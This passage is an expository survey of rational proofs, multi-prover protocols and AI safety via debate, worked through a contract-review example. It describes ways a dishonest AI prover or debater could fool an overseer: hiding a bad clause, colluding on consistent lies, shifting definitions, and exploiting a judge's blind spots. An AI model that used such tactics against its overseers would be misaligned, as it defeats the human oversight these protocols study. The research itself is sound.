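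4. Repeat the protocol many times, and accept the claim if the number of acceptances is above a threshold set in advance.

The rounding in the second step raises the average payment by at most 1/(2*u*), so at least half of the original loss remains. (The paper's lemma prints this amount as *γ*/2, with *γ* standing for the utility gap, but the proof gives 1/(2*γ*).)

After the third step, a right answer to any given question is more likely to be accepted than a wrong one. This is not yet a classical proof, because the verifier sees only one answer and does not know how often the right one would have been accepted. The fourth step needs a threshold that works for every question of the same length. Chen and colleagues therefore require the best average payment for any true claim to exceed the best average payment for any false claim by at least 1/*u*. The number *u* must also be polynomial,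 because the number of repetitions grows with its square.

Brier's rule does not meet this condition for the claim that every clause is sound. The prover earns two dollars whether it reports 100% for a flawless contract or 0% for a contract in which every clause is bad. The payment depends on how well the prover can predict the expert's draw, so the payment alone does not distinguish between these two contracts.

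The rule that pays for naming a bad clause does meet the condition, for the claim that the contract has one. If there is a bad clause, the prover can earn a dollar every time. If there is none, it can do no better than say "all sound" and earn 50 cents, which the lottery turns into an even chance of acceptance. If the expert ran this 20 times and accepted the claim only if it passed every time, a false claim would be accepted about once in a million attempts. The expert would no longer need to know what the prover wants. But this works only for the claim that there is a flaw, which the prover could have proved anyway by pointing to it. It fails for the claim that every clause is sound, because the best payment is 50 cents when that claim is true and a dollar when it is false.

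### Verifiers that cheat, and proofs without a conversation

The verifier also has a reason to cheat, because it pays the prover. When the prover truthfully reports 97%, the expert owes about $2 after drawing a sound clause and 12 cents after drawing a bad one. An expert who already knew of a bad clause could pretend to have drawn it in order to pay less. Inasawa and Yasunaga found the same weakness in the layered protocol of Guo and co-authors. In their example, the verifier can reduce a payment from 15/8 to 7/8 by choosing which of two values to check.

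Their solution is to have the two sides make the random choice together. The prover picks a random number and sends a scrambled version of it, which fixes the number without revealing it. The verifier then names its own number, and the sum of the two determines what to check. Neither side can steer the result as long as neither has the computing power to undo the scrambling or find a second number with the same scrambled version.

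A verifier could also refuse to pay. In *Fiat-Shamir Goes Rational*, Campanelli and Datta suggest handing its role to a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain and releases money automatically. Smart contracts are poorly suited to long exchanges, so the prover would ideally send a single message. The standard way to remove the verifier's questions is the *Fiat–Shamir transform*, which replaces each of the verifier's random choices with the output of a hash function (a public scrambling function) applied to the conversation so far.

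Campanelli and Datta show that this breaks two established rational proofs, one based on Brier's rule and the other a fixed-payment protocol by Campanelli and Gennaro. The verifier never reads the whole input, so the hash does not depend on all of it. In the contract example, a prover could start from a flawless contract, see that the hash selects clause 40, and then put a flaw in clause 612. The expert would still check clause 40 and pay in full for a false report.

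Adding a fingerprint of the entire contract to the hash stops this attack but allows another. Suppose half of the clauses are sound. The prover can try the false claims "at least 501 are sound", "at least 502 are sound" and so on until the hash selects a sound clause. This takes two attempts on average and almost no effort. A live verifier would draw only one clause, after hearing the claim. Campanelli and Datta suspect the problem is more general but have proved it only for these two protocols.

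### What the prover must want, know and spend

An expert who relies on a rational proof is assuming that the prover:

- wants the highest average payment, does not mind risk, and will respond to a difference as small as *B*/*u*;
- has no bribe, grudge or stake in the outcome that is worth more to it than that difference;
- knows the right answer or can work it out, and can tell which messages earn the most;
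- would spend less on working out the answer than it would lose on average by guessing, allowing for how often the guess would be right;
- cannot earn more by spreading the same effort over many quick answers, if there are other questions to answer;
- in a rational argument, does not have enough computing power to break the cryptography.

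## What changes when several provers are paid, together or against each other?

If a contract has one bad clause and a lone prover reports that every clause is sound, the prover loses two millionths of a dollar under Brier's rule. A second prover lets the expert compare two answers, which the expert cannot do with one, or pay one prover to find fault with the other's answer. The expert's gain depends on whether the provers share a payment, earn separate ones or compete for a fixed sum.

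### Provers that share one payment

In *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers*, Chen, McCauley and Singh (2015) study a verifier that pays several provers as a team. The provers can agree on a plan beforehand, but once the questions begin, each talks only to the verifier and does not see the others' messages. At the end, the verifier pays a single sum, which the provers divide using shares they chose in advance. The shares can't depend on what anyone said or how much the team earned, so each prover earns the most when the team does.

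Ordinary interactive proofs with several provers also forbid the provers from talking to each other. They can verify every problem in NEXP, while proofs with a single prover can verify only those in PSPACE, because questioning the provers separately forces them to give consistent answers. Suppose that many clauses of the contract use the word "completion" without defining it. A single prover could defend clause 40 by taking "completion" to mean the handover of the goods, and clause 612 by taking it to mean the final payment. With two provers, the expert can ask the first to defend a clause and ask the second only what "completion" means, without saying which clause is at issue. The second prover can't adapt its definition to the clause, so the first risks a mismatch if it changes its own definition from one clause to another.

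The same trick works for proofs that are far too long to read. Chen and colleagues apply it to a problem to which every problem in NEXP can be reduced. The problem is to decide whether a table with exponentially many entries can be filled in with 0s and 1s so that it passes every test on a list. The list is even longer than the table, and each test looks at three entries.

1. The first prover says whether such a table exists and how many tests the best table passes. If the two statements contradict each other, the team loses a dollar.
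2. The verifier picks two tests at random and asks the first prover for the six entries they look at. It asks the second prover for just one of the six, also picked at random.
3. If the provers disagree about that entry, the team loses a dollar.
4. If they agree but the first test fails, the team earns nothing.
5. If the first test passes, the verifier treats the number from step 1 as a forecast of whether the second test will pass, and pays the team one-eleventh of what Brier's rule gives.

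The second prover sees one entry at a time, so its answers amount to a fixed table. If the first prover departs from that table in any of its six answers, the comparison exposes it at least one time in six. The team can earn at most 2/11 of a dollar, so a one in six chance of losing a dollar slightly outweighs a five in six chance of earning that much. Eleven is the smallest whole-number denominator that makes departing from the table unprofitable.

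Step 4 prevents a less obvious kind of cheating. Forecasters normally have no control over the weather, but these provers choose the table whose results they forecast. An honest forecast earns the most under Brier's rule when the result is certain, whether that result is success or failure. Without step 4, the provers would earn as much from a table that failed every test as from one that passed them all.

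As with a single prover, Brier's rule makes the loss from a wrong answer exponentially small. Chen and colleagues also give a protocol with a large loss. It pays 50 cents for "no" and a dollar for a "yes" backed by an ordinary multi-prover proof that passes. They later used the same payment rule for single NP questions.

Paying the team also lets it establish more. An ordinary team can prove that a suitable table exists, but nobody knows how it could prove in general that none does. When there is no such table, a paid team answers "no" and collects its 50 cents. So paid teams are more powerful than ordinary ones, unless NEXP contains the opposite of each of its questions, which most complexity theorists doubt. Azar and Micali had left open whether extra provers would help.

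How much a paid team can do depends on the utility gap, which is how much the team loses by giving a wrong answer. If the loss must be a fixed share of the budget, the team can solve any problem that a polynomial-time program could solve with a fixed number of correct answers to NEXP questions. If the loss can shrink polynomially with the length of the input, the program can use polynomially many such answers, but all the questions must be fixed before any are answered. In every case two provers are enough, with one exchange of questions and answers after the opening claim.

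A team won't help catch its own members lying, though. If the expert asked one prover whether its partner was lying, answering "yes" would reduce the payment they share.

### Provers that look after themselves

In *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs*, Chen, McCauley and Singh (2017) pay each prover separately. Their first example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. The same protocol works for a contract. Suppose the expert wants to know whether any contract could meet all of a client's demands with every clause sound. The first prover either says that this is impossible or supplies a draft. If there is a draft, the expert asks the second prover to approve it or name a bad clause, and reads only the named clause, if there is one.

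| What happens | First prover earns | Second prover earns |
|---|---|---|
| The first prover says it is impossible | $1 | not asked |
| The second prover approves the draft | $2 | $1 |
| The second prover names a clause, and it is bad | $0 | $2 |
| The second prover names a clause, and it is sound | $2 | $0 |

We can work out what the provers will do by starting with the last move. If the draft has a bad clause, the second prover earns more by naming it than by approving the draft. If the draft has no bad clause, the second prover earns a dollar by approving it and nothing by making an accusation. The first prover can predict this, so it will supply a sound draft if one exists, since that earns two dollars. If none exists, it will admit that the task is impossible, since a flawed draft would earn nothing.

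The two provers are neither partners nor opponents. Both do well when the draft is sound, but they could also do well by cheating together. If no sound contract exists, the honest answer earns the first prover one dollar, while a flawed draft that the second prover approves earns the pair three dollars in total. A binding deal to split that money would leave both better off, so the protocol depends on the provers being unable to make such deals.

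It also depends on reading being free. If the first prover expects the second to read carefully, it will never submit a flawed draft. But if reading has a cost, the second prover then has no reason to read carefully, and once it stops, flawed drafts become profitable again. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the provers have unlimited computing power at no cost.

Longer protocols are harder to analyse because the provers do not see each other's messages. The usual requirement is that each prover gives its best reply, given what the others do, at every point where it might have to answer. But a prover may get a question that would never have come up if everyone had followed the plan, and then it has to guess what happened. Game theorists have proposed various rules for such guesses. Chen and colleagues avoid these rules by requiring the reply to be best whatever the prover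 believes happened. They call strategies that meet this standard a *strong sequential equilibrium*.

A game may have several strong sequential equilibria, including bad ones. For instance, two provers whose answers must fit together might both answer badly, and neither could do better by changing its own answers alone. Chen and colleagues therefore work backward from the end of the game and, in each part that forms a game of its own, keep only the equilibria that give every prover there at least as much as any rival equilibrium would. An equilibrium that passes this test throughout the game is called a *dominant* strong sequential equilibrium. A protocol counts as a non-cooperative rational proof if at least one of these exists and all of them lead the verifier to the right answer.

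Paying provers separately helps most when one answer determines the next question. Suppose a polynomial-time program has to ask *k* NEXP questions in turn. The first prover supplies all *k* answers and the final result. The verifier runs the program on those answers and fines the prover if the result does not follow. It then picks one of the *k* questions at random and has two other provers, who are paid separately, settle it. The first prover earns a dollar if its answer matches theirs and nothing if it doesn't, so one false answer costs it 1/*k* of a dollar on average. The other two have no reason to confirm a false answer, because they get no share of the first prover's earnings. If all three shared their earnings as a team, they would have a reason to, and Azar and Micali had to suppress that temptation by making later payments very small.

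If the loss from a wrong answer shrinks no faster than polynomially as the input grows, self-interested provers can settle exactly the problems in P<sup>NEXP</sup>. These are the problems a polynomial-time program can solve if it is given correct answers to NEXP questions, where each question can depend on earlier answers. Under the same condition, a team of provers can settle only the problems that can be solved when all the NEXP questions are fixed in advance. When the loss has to be a fixed share of the budget, or can be exponentially small, teams and self-interested provers can settle the same problems.

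### Provers with opposed interests

If two provers compete for a fixed sum, a secret deal between them cannot raise their total pay. Complexity theorists call such a contest a *refereed game*. One prover argues that the answer is yes, the other argues that it is no, and a referee with limited computing power decides. In a well-designed game, the prover arguing for the correct answer can win whatever its opponent does.

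Which problems the game can decide depends on whether the referee questions the provers in private. If both provers see everything, the game can decide the problems in PSPACE. If the referee can question each prover privately over many rounds, the game can decide exactly the problems in EXP, those that a computer can solve in exponential time. EXP contains PSPACE and lies inside NEXP. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* credits the EXP result to Feige and Kilian, who used the method of rewriting claims as polynomials to show that refereed games can decide every problem in EXP, and to Koller and Megiddo, who showed that they can decide no others.

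In theory, a paid team of provers can handle problems in NEXP, which is more than competing provers can do. But the guarantee for a team holds only if all its members want the money. In a refereed game, the referee gets the right answer even if the losing side is malicious, irrational or incompetent, as long as the other side plays well.

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum applied the idea to cloud computing under the name *refereed delegation*. A client pays two or more servers to run the same long program, and gets the right result as long as at least one of them is honest. If two servers report different results, the client asks each for a short fingerprint of its memory at the halfway point. If the fingerprints match, the servers diverged in the second half, and if not, in the first. The client repeats the comparison within that half, and keeps halving until it finds a single step on which the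 servers disagree, which takes about 20 comparisons for a program of a million steps. The client then carries out that step itself to see which server is wrong.

### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), then at OpenAI, proposed training AI systems through a contest of this kind with a human judge. The basic game has five rules:

1. Both debaters see the question.
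2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the debate and picks a winner. One possible instruction is to choose whoever said the most useful true thing.
5. Each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning, and one's win is the other's loss.

Once training is finished, users can skip the debate and take the opening answer.

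Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday, in which one debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. A debater that changes its answer to Hawaii loses. The debate follows a single line through an enormous tree of possible arguments, instead of listing every advantage of both places. If both debaters choose their best move each time, that line is evidence about the whole tree, much as a single game between strong Go players is evidence about which opening was better.

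In the contract example, an opponent that knows clause 612 is bad wins by naming it. If every clause is sound, an expert will find nothing wrong with whichever clause the opponent names. Either way, the expert has to check only one clause. If a dollar is at stake, the first debater loses all of it by falsely claiming that every clause is sound, which is 500,000 times what it would lose under Brier's rule.

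A claim about the number of sound clauses takes longer to check. The debaters can halve the contract repeatedly, as in Campanelli and Gennaro's protocol, but the opponent chooses which half to keep, rather than leaving it to a coin toss. With coin tosses, the expert might catch a false total only once in 1,024 attempts. An opponent who knows which clauses are bad can choose a half with a false count every time, so after ten rounds the expert reads a single clause that the first debater has described falsely. Irving and colleagues use this method to count the prime numbers below 2<sup>*n*</sup>, with a judge who checks some additions and tests whether one number is prime.

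### Why debate reaches PSPACE

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program *H* to see what debate can do in general. *H* takes the question *q* and the debaters' statements as input, and outputs 1 if the first debater wins. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

- With no statements, the judge works out *H*(*q*) alone, which covers the questions in P.
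- With one statement, the first debater wins if ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1. This is NP, where *x* is a proof that the judge can check.
- With two statements, the first debater wins if ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1. This is the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. "There is a draft *x* such that every clause *y* in it is sound" has this form.
- Each further statement adds another ∃ or ∀ and moves the debate up one level.
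- If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers PSPACE.

The first debater makes the ∃ choices and the opponent makes the ∀ choices. The formula is true exactly when the first debater has a winning statement at each turn, whatever the opponent says. So if both play as well as possible, the first debater wins if the claim is true and loses otherwise.

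The last step, from many statements to PSPACE, also uses halving. A computer with a polynomial amount of memory might run for 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, but a debater can write down the contents of the computer's memory at any moment in a message of polynomial length. The first debater says that the computation ends in "yes" and states what the memory held halfway through. The opponent picks the half that it disputes, and the first debater states the midpoint of that half. After *n* exchanges they are arguing about a single step, which the judge can check. Like rational proofs, debate cannot go beyond PSPACE, because a computer with polynomial memory could work through every possible exchange.

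Chandra and Stockmeyer proved the theorem in 1976, long before the proposal. They showed that debates of polynomial length decide exactly PSPACE, as Drucker recounts in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*. A single prover can also reach PSPACE, but its verifier needs coin tosses and claims rewritten as polynomials, whereas the judge of a debate only has to check the last step. Irving and colleagues describe the theorem as an analogy, since people are not polynomial-time programs and no trainable AI system could solve everything in PSPACE.

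### Questioning a debater that cannot remember the debate

The halving argument assumes that a debater can write down everything relevant about the midpoint. If there is too much to write down, a dishonest debater can leave the midpoint's meaning vague and settle it later to suit its case. In the contract, a debater could defend both clause 40 and clause 612 by changing what "completion" means. The opponent could point this out, but might have to explain half the contract to a judge who has little time.

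Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed a remedy called *cross-examination* in 2020. A debater can question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate and show the judge the answer. This is hard to do with people but easy with an AI system, which can be run again from a saved state. A copy from before the dispute began has no information about whether clause 40 or clause 612 is under attack. If the copy answers that "completion" means handover, the questioner attacks clause 612. If the copied debater later gives a different answer, the questioner shows the judge both.

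Cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP. A yes answer to a NEXP question has a written proof, but the proof may be exponentially long, so no debater could read it out. Instead, each copy of the debater answers a question about one small part of the proof without knowing what the other copies have said. Consistent answers amount to one fixed proof. If the claim is false, that proof contains a mistake, and an opponent powerful enough to predict the answers can find it. The judge then needs to see only the few entries involved. A lying debater can't avoid this by varying its answers from copy to copy, because the opponent can ask the same question several times until two answers conflict.

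In a paid team, the second prover does the same job by answering questions without knowing what the first one was asked. Complexity theorists had already studied forgetful players in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes* (Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor, 1995), which looks at games between two powerful players before a weak referee. According to Chen and colleagues, it showed that if the players forget what they have said, zero-sum games can cover a class that contains all of NEXP. Chen and colleagues call this forgetting a strong assumption, because it reduces the players to little more than lookup tables for the referee. There is also a practical worry that training debaters might not settle on any stable way of playing, since a dishonest debater benefits when its copies agree with one another but its opponent fails to predict them.

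### How much of a debate the judge has to read

A debate can be very long, and human time is scarce. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how many bits of the question and the debate, in total, a judge must read to be sure of the right verdict. They assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

Their main method adds one more stage to an existing debate:

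1. The first debater writes out every step of the calculation that the judge would have done to reach a verdict. Each step is a *gate*, a simple logical operation that combines two bits into one.
2. The opponent accepts the calculation or points to one gate whose output is wrong.
3. The judge reads which gate the opponent chose, then reads its output and its two inputs, and checks that one operation.

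If the calculation has *m* gates, it takes log<sub>2</sub> *m* bits to say which one is wrong, so the judge reads log<sub>2</sub> *m* + 3 bits in all. A judge in an ordinary debate does an amount of work polynomial in the length of the question, so the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of that length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this method cross-examination too, although nobody questions an earlier copy.

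The paper proves that the questions a judge can settle by reading a logarithmic number of bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a polynomial-length hint for each length of question. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on those already read, has at most 2<sup>ℓ</sup> different places to look, so the judge must read at least log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits if every one of the *n* bits in the question could matter. Letting the judge toss coins lowers this minimum by at most about three bits.

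Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a judge needs to read only about 20 bits to settle a question a million bits long, however complex the problem. When every bit of the question can affect the answer, 20 is the minimum, and their method may need more. If the judge's own calculation had a trillion gates, the judge would have to read 43 bits.

An older result seems to go further. Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor showed that for any problem in PSPACE, a judge who tosses coins needs to read only a constant number of bits of the debate, however long the question is. This is compatible with the result above because the judge can also read the whole question without it counting toward that number, and still has a constant chance of accepting a false claim. Drucker later made these debates much shorter.

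Naming one of the contract's 1,000 clauses takes ten bits. But the expert then has to judthe clause, which is not a logical operation on two bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how such judgements would affect the count, and whether debaters with limited computing power could keep the count so low.

### What debate assumes

Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. It depends partly on the judge, because if the first debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the opponent may be unable to change the judge's mind.

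The debaters' rewards also have to be opposed, so that each can win only by exposing the other and has no reason to join in a lie. Training AI systems to be as convincing as possible may sound dangerous, and Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both were honest. But nobody has a definition of honesty that the judge could apply, so the debaters could coordinate on lies that fit together.

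They also assume that the debaters are about equally strong, since a much stronger one might tell lies that the other could not refute. The obvious way to match them is to have a model debate a copy of itself. One copy may still have an advantage from speaking first or last. The debaters could remove this advantage by speaking simultaneously, or by holding two debates and swapping places.

The theorem assumes perfect play, which training doesn't achieve. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then one starts lying and wins for a while.

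Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, argue that it may be unrealistic to assume two models with the right incentives and the same abilities, one of them truthful, as debate requires. They find the need for a truthful model particularly worrying, and the formal definition seems to support them. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) states that an honest first debater must be able to win with a true claim against any opponent, and that an honest opponent must be able to defeat a false claim whatever the first debater does. The definition guarantees nothing when the claim is false and both debaters lie.

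Honesty in debate is supposed to result from the game itself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set the first debater's payoff equal to the probability that the verifier accepts its claim, and the opponent's payoff equal to one minus that probability. Whichever debater argues for the correct answer then has a strategy that gives it a higher payoff than its rival, so a debater whose only goal is to win will use it. Under the 2018 rules, neither debater has to defend a falsehood, because both can give the same answer.

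This reply works only if the debaters can find the winning moves. An opponent willing to expose clause 612 must first find it and recognise that it is bad. If it has time to read only ten clauses, it will usually miss the bad one, and the false claim will win. Making the debaters equally able does not solve this, because the false claim also wins if they are two copies of one model and neither can find clause 612. But an opponent much weaker than the drafter would be good enough if it could recognise a bad clause and had time to read all 1,000.

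## Which protocols still work when the final check is human judgement?

A debate about the contract, like most of the payment schemes, ends with the expert reading a clause. But in the theorems behind these protocols, the verifier is a computer program that can do the last check itself. Complexity theorists test whether a theorem would still hold with an expert in that role by giving every party access to the same oracle. A theorem *relativises* if it stays true whatever the oracle is.

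*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* gives human judgement, physical experiments and the web as examples of oracles. We can query any of them about a particular case but can't do algebra on them.

### A question that no expert can answer

Shamir's proof that IP = PSPACE depends on that algebra. In the earlier example, the verifier could set *x* to 57 only because it had the formula "*x* or *y*" and could turn it into a polynomial.

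Suppose we number the contract's clauses with ten bits and treat the 24 spare numbers as sound clauses. The expert's judgement is then a function of ten bits that equals 1 for a sound clause and 0 for a bad one. To check a claim about how many clauses are sound, the verifier would pick a random number for each bit, and at the end it would need the expert's verdict on clause (57, 12, 88, …), which doesn't exist. If the expert answered anyway, the answer would almost certainly not fit the polynomial the prover had described.

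That polynomial does exist. For a contract with two clauses, a sound one numbered 0 and a bad one numbered 1, it is 1 − *x*, which equals −56 when *x* is 57. But computing that value requires the verdicts on both clauses. With ten bits, the value is a weighted sum of all 1,024 verdicts, and every weight is nonzero unless one of the random numbers is 0 or 1, so the expert would have to read the whole contract to compute one number. The prover could supply the number, but the verifier would have no way to check it.

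A cleverer proof cannot get around this for every oracle. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) cites a 1994 result that IP and PSPACE differ, with probability one, when the oracle's answers are random. *Separations with Immunity Relative to a Random Oracle in Computational Complexity* (2026) constructs a family of claims of the form "every item passes", infinitely many of which are true. With a random oracle, any single-prover protocol can prove only finitely many of the true ones.

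### Debate passes the test

Debate relativises because the debaters argue only about the actual contract. They narrow their dispute to one step, such as whether the expert would call clause 612 sound, and the judge settles it by asking the expert. The theorem that debate can decide every problem in PSPACE therefore holds relative to any oracle.

Two cooperating provers can prove any claim in the larger class NEXP to a verifier that is a program, but that proof also relies on polynomials, and the result fails with a random oracle. Competing debaters who can cross-examine copies of each other let the verifier decide any claim in NEXP with any oracle.

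Irving's team at the UK's AI Security Institute turned this into a rule of thumb, which Chen and colleagues quote in *How to Avoid Debate*: a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. (These authors are Chen, Kalai and Xi, not the Chen, McCauley and Singh who studied utility gaps.)

Irving attaches several caveats to the rule. He has not defined exactly when a result fails to relativise. Someone may also find an application that breaks the rule, which would be welcome because techniques that do not relativise are often more powerful. The rule covers only cases where a person, or something equally hard to formalise, does the checking, so other methods are available for a claim like the Riemann hypothesis. A protocol that passes the test may still not be useful, because an oracle that everyone can consult represents the limits of human intuition but not those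 of the machines.

### Rational proofs pass in part

In Azar and Micali's counting protocol, the verifier always tests a real assignment, so the test can include a question to an expert. Their proof that reporting the true count earns the most works however the verifier gets the test result. The protocol therefore relativises, although this is an inference from their proof and they don't state it.

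The prover needs to know how often the oracle would say "sound". If the oracle's answers were random, the prover would have to ask it about every clause. A model that had learned from an expert's past judgements might be able to predict most of the expert's answers.

Azar and Micali's argument that rational proofs with many rounds cover PSPACE, however, relies on paying the prover a dollar if an interactive proof passes, so it fails wherever Shamir's argument does. This too is an inference. The result may still be true, because their nested counting protocol only draws real cases and could perhaps be extended to as many layers as a PSPACE problem needs. But the payments shrink with each layer, so with many layers most of them would be tiny.

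Paying the prover to count can therefore establish that every item passes, which no single-prover interactive proof can do with a random oracle. However, the prover still loses almost nothing by hiding one bad clause. The scheme that pays for naming a bad clause also works with an expert.

### What a single prover cannot save

Barbara and colleagues prove a more practical limit in the random oracle model (the ROM in their title), in which the oracle's answers are random. For some computations that put *t* questions to the oracle, the verifier cannot use a prover's help to reduce its own share of the questions towards zero as *t* grows. This holds even if the verifier can converse with the prover for many rounds and even if the prover has limited computing power.

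Their hard case is *parity*, whether a count is odd or even. Suppose a prover claims that the number of sound clauses is even, and the verifier accepts this claim at least two-thirds of the time when it is true and the prover is honest. When the number is odd, a dishonest prover can pick a clause at random and act exactly as an honest one would if the verdict on that clause were reversed. The verifier can detect this only by asking the expert about that clause. If it asks about 100 of the 1,000 clauses, it misses the altered one nine times in ten, so it accepts the false claim at least 57% of the time.

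The same argument applies to the claim that every clause is sound. If clause 612 is bad, the prover can behave as if the contract were flawless. Since the bad clause could be anywhere, the expert still has to read 667 clauses to cut the chance of missing it to one in three, the same number as without a prover.

Barbara and colleagues also show that some proofs cannot be short. To prove that an object *t* bits long passes a set of tests by the oracle, the prover may have to send a number of bits proportional to *t*, even if the verifier asks many questions.

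### Computations that tolerate a few wrong answers

Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by giving up on claims that depend on every answer. They call a computation *ε-robust* if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. They consider this a natural requirement for human judgement. People make mistakes, so a conclusion that one different answer would overturn does not mean much. Asking several people each question and taking the majority answer may make a task more robust.

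The question "Are at least half of the clauses sound?" is robust for a contract with 970 sound clauses, because 471 verdicts would have to change to reverse the answer, but not for a contract with exactly 500, where one change is enough. The definition has to hold for every input, so strictly this question meets it only if no contract comes that close to half. "Is every clause sound?" does not meet it, since one changed verdict can overturn a yes.

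Their simplest protocol for robust computations has five steps:

1. The prover runs the whole computation and records every question to the expert, with its answer.
2. It sends the verifier a *commitment* to this record, a short string made with a hash function. The commitment fixes every entry, and the prover can later reveal any one of them with evidence that it has not changed.
3. The prover uses a standard cryptographic method, due to Kilian, to prove that it knows a record that matches the commitment and leads to the claimed output. This step needs no oracle, because the answers are already in the record.
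4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and puts those questions to the expert.
5. The verifier accepts if the expert's answers match and all the proofs check out.

If more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers are false, the chance that every spot check misses them is at most (1 − ε)<sup>2/ε</sup>, which is less than 14%. If the fraction is ε or less, robustness guarantees that the output is still right. The prover has to commit to its answers before it knows which entries the expert will check, because otherwise it could put its false answers elsewhere.

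With ε at 5%, the expert answers 40 questions, whether the computation needs a thousand answers or a million. Checking the claim that every clause in a 1,000-clause contract is sound would require an ε below 0.1%, and the verifier would then need more than 2,000 spot checks.

The expert can get a fair idea of whether most clauses are sound without a prover, by reading 40 chosen at random. The protocol becomes useful when the answers feed into a long calculation, especially one in which later questions depend on earlier answers. For example, whether a payment clause is sound may depend on how the expert understood a definition, and a full review might involve thousands of such questions.

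Chen and colleagues give four protocols in all. The number of questions for the oracle depends on the setting:

| Setting | Which provers it guards against | Questions for the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Robust computation, no question depends on an earlier answer | Any | Roughly 1/ε |
| Robust computation, *d* layers of questions that depend on earlier answers | Any | Roughly *d*/ε |
| Robust computation, with or without such layers | Those with limited computing power | 2/ε |
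| Low-degree oracle | Those with limited computing power | 1 |

"Roughly" leaves out logarithmic factors and a factor that grows with the required reliability. The protocols that guard against any prover also need many more rounds.

Without cryptography, a dishonest prover could exploit the way layers of questions are checked. The verifier works backwards from the last layer, checking that each layer's questions follow from the answers before them. Each check tolerates a few errors, so several slightly different records could pass, and the prover could switch between them. To prevent this, the prover first sends a *checksum* of each layer, a summary that always differs between two different records if both are close to the true one.

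The protocol for low-degree oracles needs only one question because it uses polynomials again. It assumes that the oracle is itself a low-degree polynomial and can answer at any point. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes its questions and another that encodes the answers. The verifier picks a random point, asks the oracle the question found there, and compares the reply with the prover's answer. A single false answer changes the answer polynomial almost everywhere, so this check will probably catch it and the computation does not have to be robust.

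But this is the same question about clause (57, 12, 88, …), which an expert still cannot answer. Chen and colleagues suggest using a database such as the web as the oracle, since any database can be converted into a suitable polynomial. Someone the verifier trusts would then have to evaluate that polynomial at a random point, which generally requires reading the whole database.

Chen and colleagues have not tested their protocols in practice, and they leave open which real oversight tasks are robust. Their verifier also needs a complete description of the computation to be done, so an expert who does not know what questions a good review of the contract should cover cannot use the protocols.

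*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* shows that one prover is enough for any computation, robust or not, if the expert digitally signs every answer. The prover proves that it has a complete record with valid signatures, so the verifier does not have to consult the expert. This proof can even establish that every clause is sound. But the expert must already have judged all 1,000 clauses for the prover, so the method saves the expert work only when more than one client relies on the same review.

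### When the expert is wrong

All of these results assume that the expert's verdict is correct. Suppose instead that the expert misreads a certain kind of indemnity clause and passes it every time, so asking again does not help. In a debate, even one such mistake can decide the outcome, since the debaters choose what the expert reads. The opponent gains nothing by naming a contract's only bad clause if the expert would pass it. The opponent can also win against a flawless contract by naming a clause that the expert would wrongly reject.

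In 2025 Irving proposed a version of debate for judges who are wrong on at most a share ε of questions, when nobody knows which ones. Before the debate, the opponent chooses a set containing at most a share ε of all questions. If the debate reaches a question in that set, the opponent can replace the judge's answer with any other. When both debaters have unlimited computing power, the first debater can win exactly when it has an argument that would survive any errors on up to a share ε of questions.

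If ε is 1% and the questions are the clauses of a 1,000-clause contract, the opponent can overrule the expert on ten of them. If the expert would pass 970 clauses, the claim that at least 950 are sound survives, because at least 960 remain. The claim that every clause is sound always loses, even if the contract is flawless, because the opponent can declare any of its ten clauses bad. Once debate allows for a fallible expert, it can still save the expert time, but it can no longer establish this kind of claim, which single-prover protocols could not handle either.

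The opponent cannot list every possible question, so Irving suggests having a saved copy of the opponent decide whether each question belongs to the set. The copy starts afresh for each question so that its decisions stay consistent, and the judge tests it on a random sample to check that it does not select too many. To choose well, the copy would need to have thought through a great deal in advance, and Irving does not know how to avoid that.

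It is also unclear which set of questions ε should be a share of. If the set is everything that people normally ask lawyers, the 1,000 clauses of this contract are a tiny fraction of it, and the opponent could overrule the expert on all of them. We could instead count only the questions that come up in debates, which we can observe, but trained debaters may steer towards strange questions on which an otherwise reliable expert does badly. Either way, the error rate is an assumption. A team of specialists could estimate it by spending much longer on a sample of the questions, provided the extra time leads to better answers.

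A payment based on sampled judgements rewards the prover for predicting the expert's judgements, including the mistaken ones. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 clauses are bad but the expert would recognise only ten of them. Under Brier's rule, the prover earns the most by reporting that 99% are sound, which pays about $1.9802 on average. Reporting the true share, 97%, would pay $0.0008 less on average, so a prover that understands contracts better than the expert has a reason to hide what it knows.

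Random errors do less harm than an unknown blind spot, because anyone who knows the error rate can correct for them. If the expert has a 5% chance of misjudging any clause, in either direction, the prover's best report is 92.3%, and anyone who knows about the 5% can recover the true figure of 97%.

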